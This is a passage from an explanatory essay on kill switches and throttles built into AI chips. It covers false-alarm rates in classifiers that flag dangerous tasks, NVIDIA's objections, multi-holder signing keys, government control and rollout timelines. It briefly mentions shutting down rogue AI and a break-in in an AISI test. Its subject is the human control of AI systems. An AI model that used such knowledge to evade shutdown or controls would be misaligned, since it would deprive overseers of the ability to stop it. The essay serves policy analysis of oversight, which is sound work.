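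Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, say by contrast that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision.

Detecting rare dangers automatically also produces many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs a million tasks a day, ten of them dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag about 10 dangerous tasks and 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

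Setting a cutoff was much easier in the Karlsruhe switch, because the sodium normally stayed well below the trip temperature. Nobody has found a measurement on an AI chip that separates harmful work from harmless work so clearly.

The false alarms are the best argument for a throttle. If the company shut down every flagged task, 1,000 customers a day would lose their work. If it slowed the tasks instead, those customers would wait up to five times as long while someone investigated. But the dangerous tasks would also continue, and some would soon return to full speed if staff cleared each alarm after a quick glance.

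### Objections and replies

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch could do serious harm if it went off at the wrong time. The company's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Lawmakers could exempt such products, and Huizenga's amendment does not require security mechanisms for chips that aren't meant for AI data centres. But an exemption by type of chip wouldn't cover a hospital that rents computing from a data centre. The data centre's operator would need to know which work couldn't stop, as it would before cutting the building's power.

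NVIDIA also calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers" and compares them to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. That chip encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found serious flaws. The comparison only partly fits Petrie's design, which is public, gives nobody access to the user's data and stores no secret on the chip. But the signing key is still an obvious target, because a thief could use it to unlock chips and an attacker who destroyed every copy of it would permanently disable them.

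Petrie's main answer is to keep backups in several places and require several key holders to sign together. If any three of five holders can issue a licence, a thief needs three keys, and the chips keep working if two holders lose theirs. But any three holders could also stop every chip by refusing to sign. Requiring all five to sign would make theft harder still, but a single holder could then stop every chip. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage in either case.

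This matters most when the key holders are governments. Ansari expects many countries to reject chips that the United States could disable from abroad, and warns that authoritarian governments might abuse the same power at home. Even the IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't switch off their reactors. Requiring a majority of several governments to approve licences would make it harder for any one of them to abuse the system, but nobody has worked out a detailed scheme. If only a smaller group of countries agreed to one, the others might buy chips elsewhere.

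Chipmakers would have to build these designs, and Petrie acknowledges that the leading companies' support is essential. NVIDIA compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Telling buyers about the switch would address NVIDIA's complaint about secrecy, but not its complaint that someone else would control the product.

Still, claims that a security feature is impossible deserve some caution. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, and tracking a chip is much easier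 than building thousands of locks into it. Ansari recommends that governments fund research on the harder mechanisms before they pass laws that depend on them.

Even with the industry's support, the locks would take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years before enough of the world's AI chips had them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that existing chips would keep running without any such control in the meantime, but argues that the share of uncontrolled computing would fall as new chips came into use. It compares the controls to door locks, which are worth having even though they don't prevent every burglary.

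Older chips' share of total computing power could fall quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, the older chips would provide only about 4% of the total after four years. It would then be hard to train one of the largest models without permission. The locks would do much less against a break-in like the one in AISI's test, which may have needed no more computing power than four H100s provide.
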